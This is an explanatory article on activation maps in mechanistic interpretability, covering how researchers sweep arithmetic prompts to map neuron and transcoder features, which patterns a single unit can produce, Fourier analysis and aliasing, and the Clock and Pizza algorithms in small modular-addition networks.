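# Activation maps: finding what a neural network feature responds to by sweeping its inputs

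## What an activation map is and how one is made

An activation map is a plot of how strongly one internal component of a neural network responds across a family of related inputs. To make one, a researcher writes an input with one or two blanks, fills the blanks with every value in some range, runs the network on each version, and records the component's activity each time. The best-known maps come from arithmetic. A language model will complete "36+59=" with "95", so a researcher can run it on all 10,000 sums a+b with a and b from 0 to 99, then colour each cell of a 100 by 100 grid by one component's activity. Some grids are blank or speckled. Others have stripes so regular that the researcher can immediately guess a rule, such as that the component is active when the second number ends in 9.

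Activation maps are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal parts. Training sets the network's weights automatically, without anyone choosing what each component does, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a component responds to.

Physiologists also had to work out what individual nerve cells respond to. In the 1930s Haldan Keffer Hartline moved a small spot of light across a frog's retina while recording from a single optic nerve fibre, and used the term receptive field for the region where light changed the fibre's firing. Some twenty years later David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats bars of light at different angles and found cells in the visual cortex that fired strongly for one orientation and hardly at all for others. A graph of a cell's firing against the angle is called a tuning curve,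 and an activation map with a single axis is the same kind of graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls its units "features" in reference to the "feature detectors" of neuroscience. A neural network is much easier to study than nerve cells because it gives practically the same response each time, however often it is tested, and a researcher can record all of its components at once.

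### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. At each token's position it holds a long vector, the residual stream, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. A layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

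In "226-68=" the two numbers sit at different positions, so attention has to move them to the same position before an MLP can combine them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced this in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers raise the logit of the answer.

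An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. In the plain design a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector x and applies a nonlinear function σ, which flattens negative values to zero or nearly zero:

activation = σ(w · x)

The block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector and adds up the results. Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary gives its output weights, the amounts by which the neuron directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

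Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input:

activation = σ(g · x) × (w · x)

*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, which is used in Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral, as the most widely adopted design. Google's Gemma models use a similar design, GeGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). Only one of the two factors passes through σ, so a gated neuron can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) follows the usual convention of treating the product, which multiplies the output vector, as the neuron's activation. A map of the gate alone could look quite different from a map of this product.

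Neurons are awkward to map because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output from a very large number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold, so its activation is never negative. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A feature's map therefore describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only as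 far as the transcoder reproduces the model's MLP outputs accurately.

A map shows a unit's activity but not what that activity does. Researchers study its effects by intervening on the unit. Ablation replaces the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and measures what changes in the output. Activation patching replaces it with an activation from another run. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues stored activations from "21+17=", inserted them one at a time while the model processed "226-68=", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. Attribution estimates how much a unit contributed on a given input. In its simplest form, which Ameisen and colleagues use between features, it is the unit's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to its target.

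### The procedure and its choices

For a sum, the steps are these:

1. Choose a template, the fixed wording around the values, such as "calc: a+b=".
2. Choose the ranges. With a and b from 0 to 99 there are 10,000 prompts.
3. Choose a unit, and the token position at which to record it.
4. Run the model on every prompt and store the unit's activation at that position.
5. Put the stored values in a table with one column for each a and one row for each b, and colour each cell by its value.

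Researchers call steps 1 to 4 a sweep. One sweep can produce maps for every unit in the model, since the program can store all the activations as it runs. Deciding which maps to examine is harder. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one by one, ranked them by their effect on the answer, and kept the top 200 in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the total. Ranking by effect is better than picking the most striking maps, because a unit can have a striking pattern and no influence on the answer.

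The template affects how well the model does the task. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before each sum because an 18-layer research model that they studied alongside Haiku did much better with it. Haiku didn't need the prefix, and they kept it there only to compare the two models directly. Nikankin and colleagues used the bare sum without worked examples, because examples might involve components with no direct link to arithmetic. On these prompts, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, while Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, got only 30%. A map from Pythia records its unit just as accurately, but most of the cells are for sums that the model got wrong. Different wording may also change the map itself. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines this question for symbols, text and code.

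The ranges depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues swept both numbers from 0 to 300, about 90,000 prompts for each operation, and dropped every prompt whose answer was not a single token. Llama3 has single tokens for numbers up to 1,000, which covers every sum in this range. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J the limit is 520, so an addition map loses the corner where a+b exceeds 520. Every subtraction map loses the half where the answer would be negative. A reader who doesn't know about these exclusions could mistake missing data for inactivity. This kind of sweep barely works with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, which break most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. If 59 is split into two tokens, its value is spread over two positions, and the token after the equals sign may be only the first digit of the answer. Because of this splitting, *Data-driven Circuit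 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) confined its arithmetic experiments to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Researchers have to sample larger ranges. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) drew 800 of the 320,400 pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. That was enough to study the overall geometry of the model's activations, but it would leave a map of one unit almost empty. Sampling at regular steps can also mislead. If the axes include only multiples of ten, every number ends in 0, and a unit that responds to last digits will look either always on or always off.

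Most arithmetic studies record at the equals sign, immediately before the model's answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors* chose this position expecting it to carry information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues found evidence for this in Llama3-8B, where a simple classifier could recover the answer with high accuracy only from the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. Earlier positions give poorer maps because each position can attend only to itself and the positions before it. A unit recorded at the first number therefore cannot depend on the second, and its map can show only stripes across one axis.

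Plotting software often stretches the colour scale from the lowest value in the map to the highest, so a unit that varies only between 9.5 and 10 can look as sharply striped as one that switches between 0 and 10. A scale that starts at zero hides negative activations. This is harmless for transcoder features, which have none, but can be a serious omission for gated neurons.

Raw activations are also not comparable between two neurons. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains why for SwiGLU. Multiplying the weights w by a constant c and dividing the output vector by c changes the activation by a factor of c but leaves the neuron's contribution to the network the same. A negative c would flip every sign in the map. The intensity of a cell therefore means little except in comparison with other cells of the same map.

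Multiplying the activation by the output weights cancels the constant. Nikankin and colleagues build a second grid, in which cell (a, b) holds the neuron's output weight for the correct answer, a+b, and multiply it cell by cell with the activation map. The product is how much the neuron directly raises the right answer on each prompt. Unlike the activation map, it can be compared across neurons.

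### Operand, output weight and embedding weight plots

Ameisen and colleagues plot a feature's activity and its weights separately. Their operand plot is an activation map that shows the feature's activity at the equals sign on the 100 by 100 grid of prompts "calc: a+b=". They call operand plots complete descriptions of the features as functions on this restricted domain, which is fair because the grid includes every prompt in the family.

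Their output weight plot shows the feature's direct effect on the logit of each number token from 0 to 99. In an appendix that uses the same format, red marks the tokens a feature promotes and blue marks the tokens it suppresses. During the analysis itself, they looked at all the tokens from 0 to 999, because a plot that stops at 99 cannot distinguish a feature that promotes only 95 from one that promotes 95, 195, 295 and so on.

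The embedding weight plot is for features that are active on the numbers themselves, before the equals sign. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. The plot shows the direct effect of each number's embedding on the feature.

Both weight plots are computed directly from the weights, without a sweep. They cover only the direct path, so a feature that works mainly through later layers may matter a good deal even if its output weight plot is uninformative. The operand plot shows when the feature is active but not what effect it then has.

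### Reading the shapes

Most of the legible maps show one of a few shapes. The table shows an idealised version of each shape on the 100 by 100 grid, with *a* on the horizontal axis, and gives the number of cells it covers.

| Shape | Condition | Active cells |
|---|---|---|
| One thick vertical stripe | a is in the 50s | 1,000 |
| Thin vertical stripes, ten apart | a ends in 9 | 1,000 |
| One thin diagonal | a+b is 95 | 96 |
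| Thin diagonals, ten apart | a+b ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| One diagonal band | a+b is from 88 to 96 | 837 |
| Grid of points, ten apart | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | 100 |
| Small patch | a is within 3 of 36 and b within 3 of 60 | 49 |
| Isolated point | a is 36 and b is 59 | 1 |

A stripe parallel to an axis means that only one of the numbers matters. A diagonal stripe means that the sum matters if b falls by one whenever a rises by one, since this keeps the sum constant. These diagonals fall from left to right when zero is at the bottom left, but many programs put row zero at the top, which makes them rise. Lines of constant difference, such as the 100 cells where a equals b, slope the opposite way, so a reader who doesn't check the axes can mistake a unit that compares two numbers for one that adds them.

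The width of a stripe or band measures precision. Regular spacing suggests that a remainder matters; for example, lines ten apart mean that the last digit matters. A grid of points appears when a condition on each number is joined by "and", and a lattice of complete lines appears when the conditions are joined by "or". For example, "either number ends in 9" covers 1,900 cells, while "both numbers end in 9" covers only the 100 cells where those lines cross.

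Real maps are messier than the table. Ameisen and colleagues found features whose ranges had fuzzy edges and widths from 2 to 50, features active on nearly every prompt, and hybrids that fit no single description. They assigned the labels by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose three units are active on "36+59=" and a sweep gives each a clean map. The first is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. Ten numbers below 100 have each ending, so each order covers 10 × 10 cells, for a total of 200. The second is active whenever the sum ends in 5. For any a, exactly ten values of b give such a sum, so the unit is active in 1,000 cells. The third is active when the sum is from 88 to 96. A sum s below 100 occurs in s+1 cells, so the total is 89 + 90 + … + 97, or 837.

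None of these maps identifies the answer alone, but the second and third do together, because 95 is the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5. They overlap on the diagonal of 96 cells where a+b is 95. This works only if the band is narrow enough. Any ten consecutive sums include exactly one that ends in 5, but a band from 85 to 99 would include both 85 and 95. A rough estimate of the sum and its exact last digit are therefore enough to determine the answer, which is why such combinations matter so much in accounts of how language models add.

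The first map lies inside the second, since 6 and 9 make 15, but it fills only a fifth of it. The remaining 800 cells belong to the other pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 7 and 8, with 200 cells each. The two maps are easy to tell apart on the grid because the first consists of scattered points and the second of unbroken diagonals.

### Sweeps compared with example texts

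The more common way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the model over a large body of ordinary text and collect the passages where the unit is most active. Ameisen and colleagues do this for all their features, and also include passages with lower activation. The method works for any unit, including the great majority for which nobody could write a template, and it can reveal uses that no one would have thought to test with a sweep.

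Working from texts alone, they thought an addition feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" was a feature for "the sum ends in 5". This is an easy mistake because a number ending in 5 tends to come next in the arithmetic passages where the feature is active. The two descriptions differ in the 800 cells where the sum ends in 5 and the feature is inactive, and a collection of passages chosen for high activity leaves out inactive cases. They also had trouble telling apart features for approximate size at different scales. In other cases they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. A sweep includes each pair of numbers exactly once, however rare the pair is in ordinary text.

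## Which patterns a single unit can and cannot produce

A single unit that only adds up its inputs cannot produce every pattern of active and inactive cells. For example, it cannot by itself produce the diagonal stripe that appears when a unit is active only for one particular sum of two numbers. When a map shows such a stripe, either an earlier part of the network has already combined the two numbers, or the unit does more than add up its inputs.

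### The parallelogram constraint

Take a unit that adds up its inputs, and suppose that each number makes its own separate contribution. If the first number is x and the second is y, the unit's input before any threshold is

f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y)

The functions u and v can be anything at all. Now take two pairs, (x, y) and (z, w), and swap their second numbers. The total stays the same, because u(x), u(z), v(y) and v(w) appear once on each side:

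f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

Suppose the unit is active when its input exceeds a threshold θ. If both inputs on the left exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, so at least one input on the right must exceed θ. A unit that is active on (x, y) and (z, w) must therefore be active on (x, w) or (z, y). Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. On the grid, the four pairs are the corners of a rectangle, and two opposite corners cannot be active while the other two are inactive.

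For example, a unit for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Whatever its weights and threshold, the unit must also be active on at least one of these, so it cannot detect a sum of 5.

The smallest pattern that a single unit cannot produce is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) proves this using the two input weights. Both weights must be at least the unit's threshold θ, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate the unit, and θ must be positive, so that (0, 0) does not. The weights then add up to at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also activates on (1, 1), where XOR is false.

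A single unit can produce a map only if, for every two columns, the active rows of one include all the active rows of the other. Otherwise each column has an active cell in a row where the other has an inactive one, and those four cells break the constraint. Conversely, a single unit can produce any map that passes this test. If the columns are ranked from most active cells to fewest, the unit's input can be the number of active cells in row b minus the rank of column a. A unit that is active whenever this input is zero or more reproduces the map.

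Many common shapes pass the test. In a map of vertical stripes, every column is either full or empty. In a grid of points or a small patch, all the non-empty columns have the same active rows. A one-sided condition such as "a+b is more than 90" also passes, because the active part of the column only grows as a increases. Diagonal lines and bands fail. For example, in the band where a+b is from 88 to 96, the column for a=0 is active in rows 88 to 96 and the column for a=20 is active in rows 68 to 76, so their active rows don't overlap.

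A single unit also cannot detect only the pairs in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. If it is active on both 6+9 and 9+6, it must also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. One step is enough to detect a 6 followed by a 9, but detecting both orders without including 6+6 or 9+9 takes more than one.

### How an intermediate layer helps

Two layers can produce patterns that a single unit cannot. A unit for "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" is active on 100 cells. Ten such units, one for each last digit of a, cover the 1,000 cells where the sum ends in 5. A unit in a later layer can add their outputs and be active on exactly those cells. The constraint doesn't apply to this later unit, because each of its inputs depends on both numbers together. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the lookup-table features they found in Claude provide this intermediate step.

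A network can also detect a sum of 5 without a lookup table. *Neural Logic* builds XOR from "a or b" and "not both a and b", and a similar construction works here. One unit switches on when a+b is at least 5, and another when it is at least 6. Both units are possible because both conditions are one-sided. A later unit that subtracts the second unit's output from the first's is active only when the sum is exactly 5. This takes two intermediate units, whereas a table of the pairs from 0+5 to 5+0 takes six. The constraint therefore proves that an intermediate step exists, but a researcher has to look at the actual units to find out what it is.

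### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that each number contributes separately. When attention brings the two numbers together at the equals sign, each has its own term only if the attention weights stay the same across all four prompts. The model also normalises the residual stream before each block, which rescales it. Ameisen and colleagues make the interactions between features exactly linear by freezing the attention patterns and the scaling factors at their values on one prompt. Across the thousands of prompts in a sweep, both the patterns and the factors can change.

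If the threshold is zero, rescaling alone does not change which cells are active, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. With a positive threshold, which transcoder features often have, rescaling can lift one cell over the threshold and leave another below it. An earlier MLP block may also have combined the numbers.

Gated neurons raise a bigger problem because they multiply two weighted sums, the gate input g and the up input u, after applying a nonlinearity to g. This can break the constraint. For example, suppose each operand is coded as +1 or −1, and g and u both equal the sum of the operands. In SwiGLU, the nonlinearity is SiLU(g) = g/(1+e^(−g)), which is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative.

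| Operands | g and u | SiLU(g) × u |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 3.52 |
| −1, −1 | −2 | 0.48 |
| +1, −1 or −1, +1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is active on both matching pairs and on neither mixed pair. A unit that only adds cannot produce this pattern. But the result depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses between active and inactive. At any cut-off above 0.48, the neuron counts as active only on (+1, +1), which a unit that only adds can produce.

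Real neurons don't look much like this one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined gated neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that a neuron's gate and up weights are roughly perpendicular, not identical, and that the gate input is usually positive when the activation is large. The case in the table's middle row would therefore be uncommon.

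The constraint can still fail under those conditions. Let g = 1 + (a−b)/2 and u = 1 − (a−b)/2, again with operands of +1 or −1. On matching pairs both inputs are 1 and the activation is SiLU(1), or 0.73. On mixed pairs one input is 2 and the other is 0, so the activation is 0. The gate is never negative, and the two weight vectors can be exactly perpendicular if the constant part of the residual stream that supplies the 1s has the right length.

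When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is nearly the plain product of the two inputs:

g × u = ((g+u)² − (g−u)²) / 4

A large positive activation needs a large g+u, and a large negative one needs a large g−u. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, a positive one whose input direction is the sum of the up and gate weights and a negative one whose input direction is their difference. If g−u hardly changed during a sweep, the positive unit would depend only on g+u, which has one term per operand, so the constraint would hold approximately. In the example with perpendicular weights, however, g+u is 2 for every pair and only g−u changes.

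Mapping the gate and up inputs separately therefore helps, since each is an ordinary weighted sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) does this for 28 neurons that take part in addition in Llama-3.1-8B. It calls a neuron "split" if its gate input depends mainly on one operand and its up input on the other, and "mixed" if both inputs depend on both operands. A split neuron satisfies the constraint as long as both inputs are positive, because the logarithm of the product is then a sum of one term per operand. A mixed neuron need not satisfy it, and all 28 neurons were mixed on plain addition prompts.

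Gated neurons are also rarely exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for which ones count as active. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep a fixed number of the largest activations in each layer. In Qwen 3 models, the resulting cut-off grows by an order of magnitude from the early layers to the late ones, so a single cut-off would not work for the whole model.

### Adding two waves

Some units respond to numbers periodically. In the simplest case, the unit's input is a sum of one cosine per operand, cos(wa) + cos(wb), where w = 2π/T and T is the period. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) calls neurons of this form, with a phase shift inside each cosine, "simple neurons". It uses them to model the first layer of small networks that learn modular addition, which is finding the remainder of a+b after division by a fixed number.

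Write s for w(a+b)/2 and d for w(a−b)/2, so that wa = s+d and wb = s−d. The standard formulas for the cosine of a sum and of a difference are

cos(s+d) = cos s cos d − sin s sin d

cos(s−d) = cos s cos d + sin s sin d

When they are added, the sine terms cancel:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

The unit's input varies between pairs with the same sum, so the unit does not detect sums, even though one factor on the right depends on a+b. With a period of ten, for example, pairs that sum to 10 give an input of 2 for 0+10, 0.62 for 2+8, −0.62 for 3+7 and −2 for 5+5. The peaks lie where both numbers are multiples of ten, and the troughs where both end in 5. The input is zero wherever a+b or a−b is an odd multiple of 5, and these lines cut the grid into diamonds. A threshold at zero leaves only the positive diamonds. The resulting map necessarily passes the column test, because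 the input is a sum of one term per operand.

If both cosines have the same phase shift φ, the sum factor becomes cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) and the difference factor doesn't change. So all such units with the same period are weak on the same cells, where a and b are half a period apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues saw this when they renumbered the inputs and added up the maps of all the neurons that shared a frequency. In three of their four network designs, the total was strongest near a=b and faded with distance from that line. Researchers had earlier used this dependence on a−b to identify the Pizza algorithm, one proposed account of how such networks add. In the fourth design, which concatenates the two numbers' vectors instead of adding them, the total was nearly even. They attribute this to independent phases for the two operands, which put the weak cells in different places for different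 neurons.

Units like these can still produce a sum between them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers many units with the same frequency and evenly spread phases. Each applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The proof gives each unit an output weight for each possible answer c, equal to a cosine whose phase is the sum of the unit's two phases. With modulus P and frequency k, the average contribution to answer c is then

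(4 / 3π²) × cos(2πk(c − a − b) / P)

This average is largest when c is the correct remainder. Without the ReLU, it would be zero for every c. The ReLU therefore creates the signal about the sum, although no individual unit's map shows diagonal stripes.

### Summarising a map by its waves

With thousands of maps to sort, researchers often want a numerical summary. For periodic maps the usual tool is the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a combination of waves. If m(a, b) is the activation in each cell of an N by N grid, the transform is

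F(k, l) = Σ m(a, b) e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/N)

where the sum runs over all cells. The squared size of F(k, l) is the strength of the wave that makes k cycles along the a axis and l cycles along the b axis. On a 100 by 100 grid, ten cycles mean a period of ten.

| Frequencies with most of the strength | What the map depends on |
|---|---|
| l = 0 | a alone |
| k = 0 | b alone |
| k = l | a+b |
| k = −l | a−b |

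Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group neurons by the main frequency that this transform finds in each map.

For the unit with two cosines of period ten, all the strength is at k=10, l=0 and k=0, l=10 and the matching negative frequencies, so none is at k=l. By calculation, after a threshold at zero, about 73% of the map's variation is in the original two waves, 12% is in patterns that depend only on a+b, and 12% is in patterns that depend only on a−b.

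Most of the small remainder is at twice the original frequency. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that the largest secondary frequency of its ReLU neurons is almost always twice the main one, for example 24 for neurons of frequency 12. Thresholds add such frequencies by themselves, so a second peak doesn't necessarily mean that the unit follows a second rule.

Sharp edges add even more periods to the spectrum. A unit that is active exactly when the sum ends in 5 has equally strong waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, so its spectrum lists five periods for one rule. The strengths alone also can't distinguish it from a unit for sums ending in 7, because they don't depend on where the stripes are. Other rules are not periodic. Ameisen and colleagues note that features for numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, have no good description in Fourier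 terms.

The transform treats opposite edges of the grid as neighbours. This is correct for modular addition, where the highest number is next to 0, but not for ordinary addition. There, a unit whose activation rises as the input goes from 0 to 99 appears to drop at the edge. The transform represents this drop with waves, the strongest with a period of 100, even though the unit's activation doesn't repeat.

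The pattern also depends on the order of the numbers along the axes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that learned modular multiplication. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its Fourier strength at one frequency. After the numbers were reordered by discrete logarithm, 496 did, and the maps showed clear diagonal stripes.

A map that looks like noise may be perfectly regular when the inputs are put in an order that the researcher hasn't tried. One such order is by discrete logarithm, the exponent that gives each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which includes every number except 0. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 5.

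### Misleading samples

Steps of ten hide the last digit, but other step sizes can be worse because they show a regular pattern with the wrong period. For example, steps of 9 starting from 0 give numbers ending in 0, 9, 8, 7 and so on. In this sweep, a unit for numbers ending in 0 is active at 0 and not again until 90, so its period appears to be 90 instead of 10.

This effect is called aliasing. At a step of d, a wave of period T gives the same readings as a wave of frequency |1/T − 1/d|, and here 1/9 − 1/10 is 1/90. A sweep shows a smooth wave at its true period if the step is less than half that period, so steps of up to 4 are safe for a period of 10. Steps that small can still miss the activity of a unit with sharp edges. For example, a sweep in steps of 4 from 0 reaches only even numbers, so a unit for numbers ending in 5 would look permanently inactive.

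Aliasing also happens when a sweep includes every number. *Modular addition without black-boxes* lists 15 rather than 44 as the secondary frequency for neurons of frequency 22, because a cosine with 44 cycles has the same values on 59 points as one with 15.

The range of a sweep can also make a pattern ambiguous. A sweep from 0 to 99 covers only one cycle of a wave with a period of 100, so a single hump could be part of a repeating pattern or come from a unit that responds only to numbers around 50. Extending the axis to 199 would distinguish the two. Patterns in the sum are easier to judge because a+b reaches 198 on the same grid, which covers almost two cycles.

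Feucht and colleagues tested Llama on plain addition and on questions about weekdays, months and hours, and looked for periodic directions in the part of its activations that carries the answer. They found a clear match for a period of 100 only in plain addition, and they attribute this to the range of the sums, since only plain addition had sums above 100. The month questions had sums of at most 36. A wave with a period of 100 completes only about a third of a cycle in that range, so on a map it would look like a gentle slope or curve.

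### What averaging conceals

To save space, a researcher can average a unit's activation over all pairs with the same sum and plot a single curve. Feucht and colleagues use such averages to show the periods of the Llama neurons. They also plot full grids, which are needed because averaging removes every difference between pairs with the same sum.

Averaging activations over pairs whose sums share a last digit can hide much of a unit's behavior. For the unit with two cosines of period ten, thresholded at zero, the average is 0.65 for sums ending in 0 and falls smoothly to 0 for sums ending in 5. This curve makes the unit look like a soft detector of sums that end in 0, but its activation is 2 on 10+20 and 0 on 15+15, although both sums are 30.

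*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a study of modular addition, measures this loss with a "Fourier fraction", the share of the variation in a set of maps that remains after averaging over pairs with the same sum. It is 1 if the maps depend only on the sum and 0 if the averages are flat. For the thresholded unit it is about 0.12, so the curve leaves out about 88% of the variation. Before the threshold it is exactly 0, because the map's strong peaks and troughs average out to a flat line.

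On an ordinary 100 by 100 grid, some averages are also more reliable than others. The average for a sum of 99 includes 100 pairs, but those for sums of 0 and 198 include only one each, so a single unusual prompt can distort the ends of the curve.

Feucht and colleagues describe a Llama neuron that responds to even sums only when both numbers are even. About half of the pairs that add up to each even sum are two odd numbers, such as 3+5, and the neuron does not respond to those. Averaging its activations by sum would make it look like a detector of even sums with half its real strength.

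## Complete maps of small networks trained on modular arithmetic

Researchers can easily run a small network trained only on modular addition on every possible input. If the modulus is 113, the inputs are the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. A sweep of a language model, by contrast, covers only one template, and a unit may behave differently in other text. Each pair also has a known answer, so researchers can check any account of the computation against everything the network does. Since 2023 they have largely agreed that the maps are periodic, but they have not agreed on the algorithm behind them, even though a clear map should be more likely to settle that question here than in other networks.

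### Periodic maps read as trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the other 70%. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

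The finished network was periodic throughout. The map of neuron 0 had a frequency of 42, meaning 42 cycles over the 113 numbers, and a map of one head's attention to the first number had a frequency of 35. The same five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) dominated the embeddings, the neurons' output weights and the logits. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network was using trigonometry. With w = 2πk/113 for a frequency k, the steps are:

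1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP blocks compute cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and likewise sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output weights turn these into cos(w(a+b−c)) for each possible answer c.
4. The network adds up the results for all five frequencies. Every wave peaks at the correct c, and elsewhere they mostly cancel.

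The weights supported this reading. The output weights depended on only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, one cosine and one sine direction for each frequency. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), and their sum is very nearly a multiple of the formula in step 2. Functions of a+b alone explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each of the ten directions.

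Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the right answer. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted waves of one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend on a+b | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
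| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The loss fell when they kept only the parts that depend on a+b, so the other parts don't help with the answer. Yet those other parts make up most of a neuron's map. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained multilayer perceptrons on the same modulus and found that functions of a+b explained only 12% of the variation in the neurons' activations, the same share as for the thresholded sum of two cosines in the previous section. The signal about the sum is therefore weak in any one neuron's map and becomes useful only when the network adds up many neurons.

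The ablations also did not fully explain step 2, which needs products of sines and cosines. A ReLU neuron cannot compute these products directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that such products fit the attention heads and most neurons well, but did not explain how the ReLU helps to produce them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found that very similar networks could learn a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention. In the other they fixed the attention at a constant, so that it could only add the two numbers' embeddings together. The second kind learned an algorithm that they called the Pizza:

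1. Place a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb, as the Clock does.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. It lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, by the identity for adding two cosines.
3. Double the midpoint's angle. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because pairs of them can produce absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
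4. Compare the result with the angle of each possible answer c.

On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. The Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two positions, which is at 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. It then doubles the angle to get 30°. Midpoints for different answers lie on different lines through the centre, so they divide the face into slices.

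Zhong and colleagues traced the doubling through one network's weights. For one circle, the network used 44 hidden neurons, each responding to a different mixture of the midpoint's two coordinates. No neuron doubled the angle alone, but the neurons' weighted sum closely followed 8 cos(2t+2), where t is the midpoint's angle.

The two algorithms give different logits for an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

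Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For the correct answer, cos(w(a+b−c)) is 1, so the Clock gives every pair the same logit, but the Pizza gives a lower logit to pairs further apart on the circle. On the clock face, the Pizza's logit is 0.97 for 12+1 and 0.26 for 10+3, although both sums are 1 o'clock. It fails completely for opposite numbers. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so the Pizza cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another.

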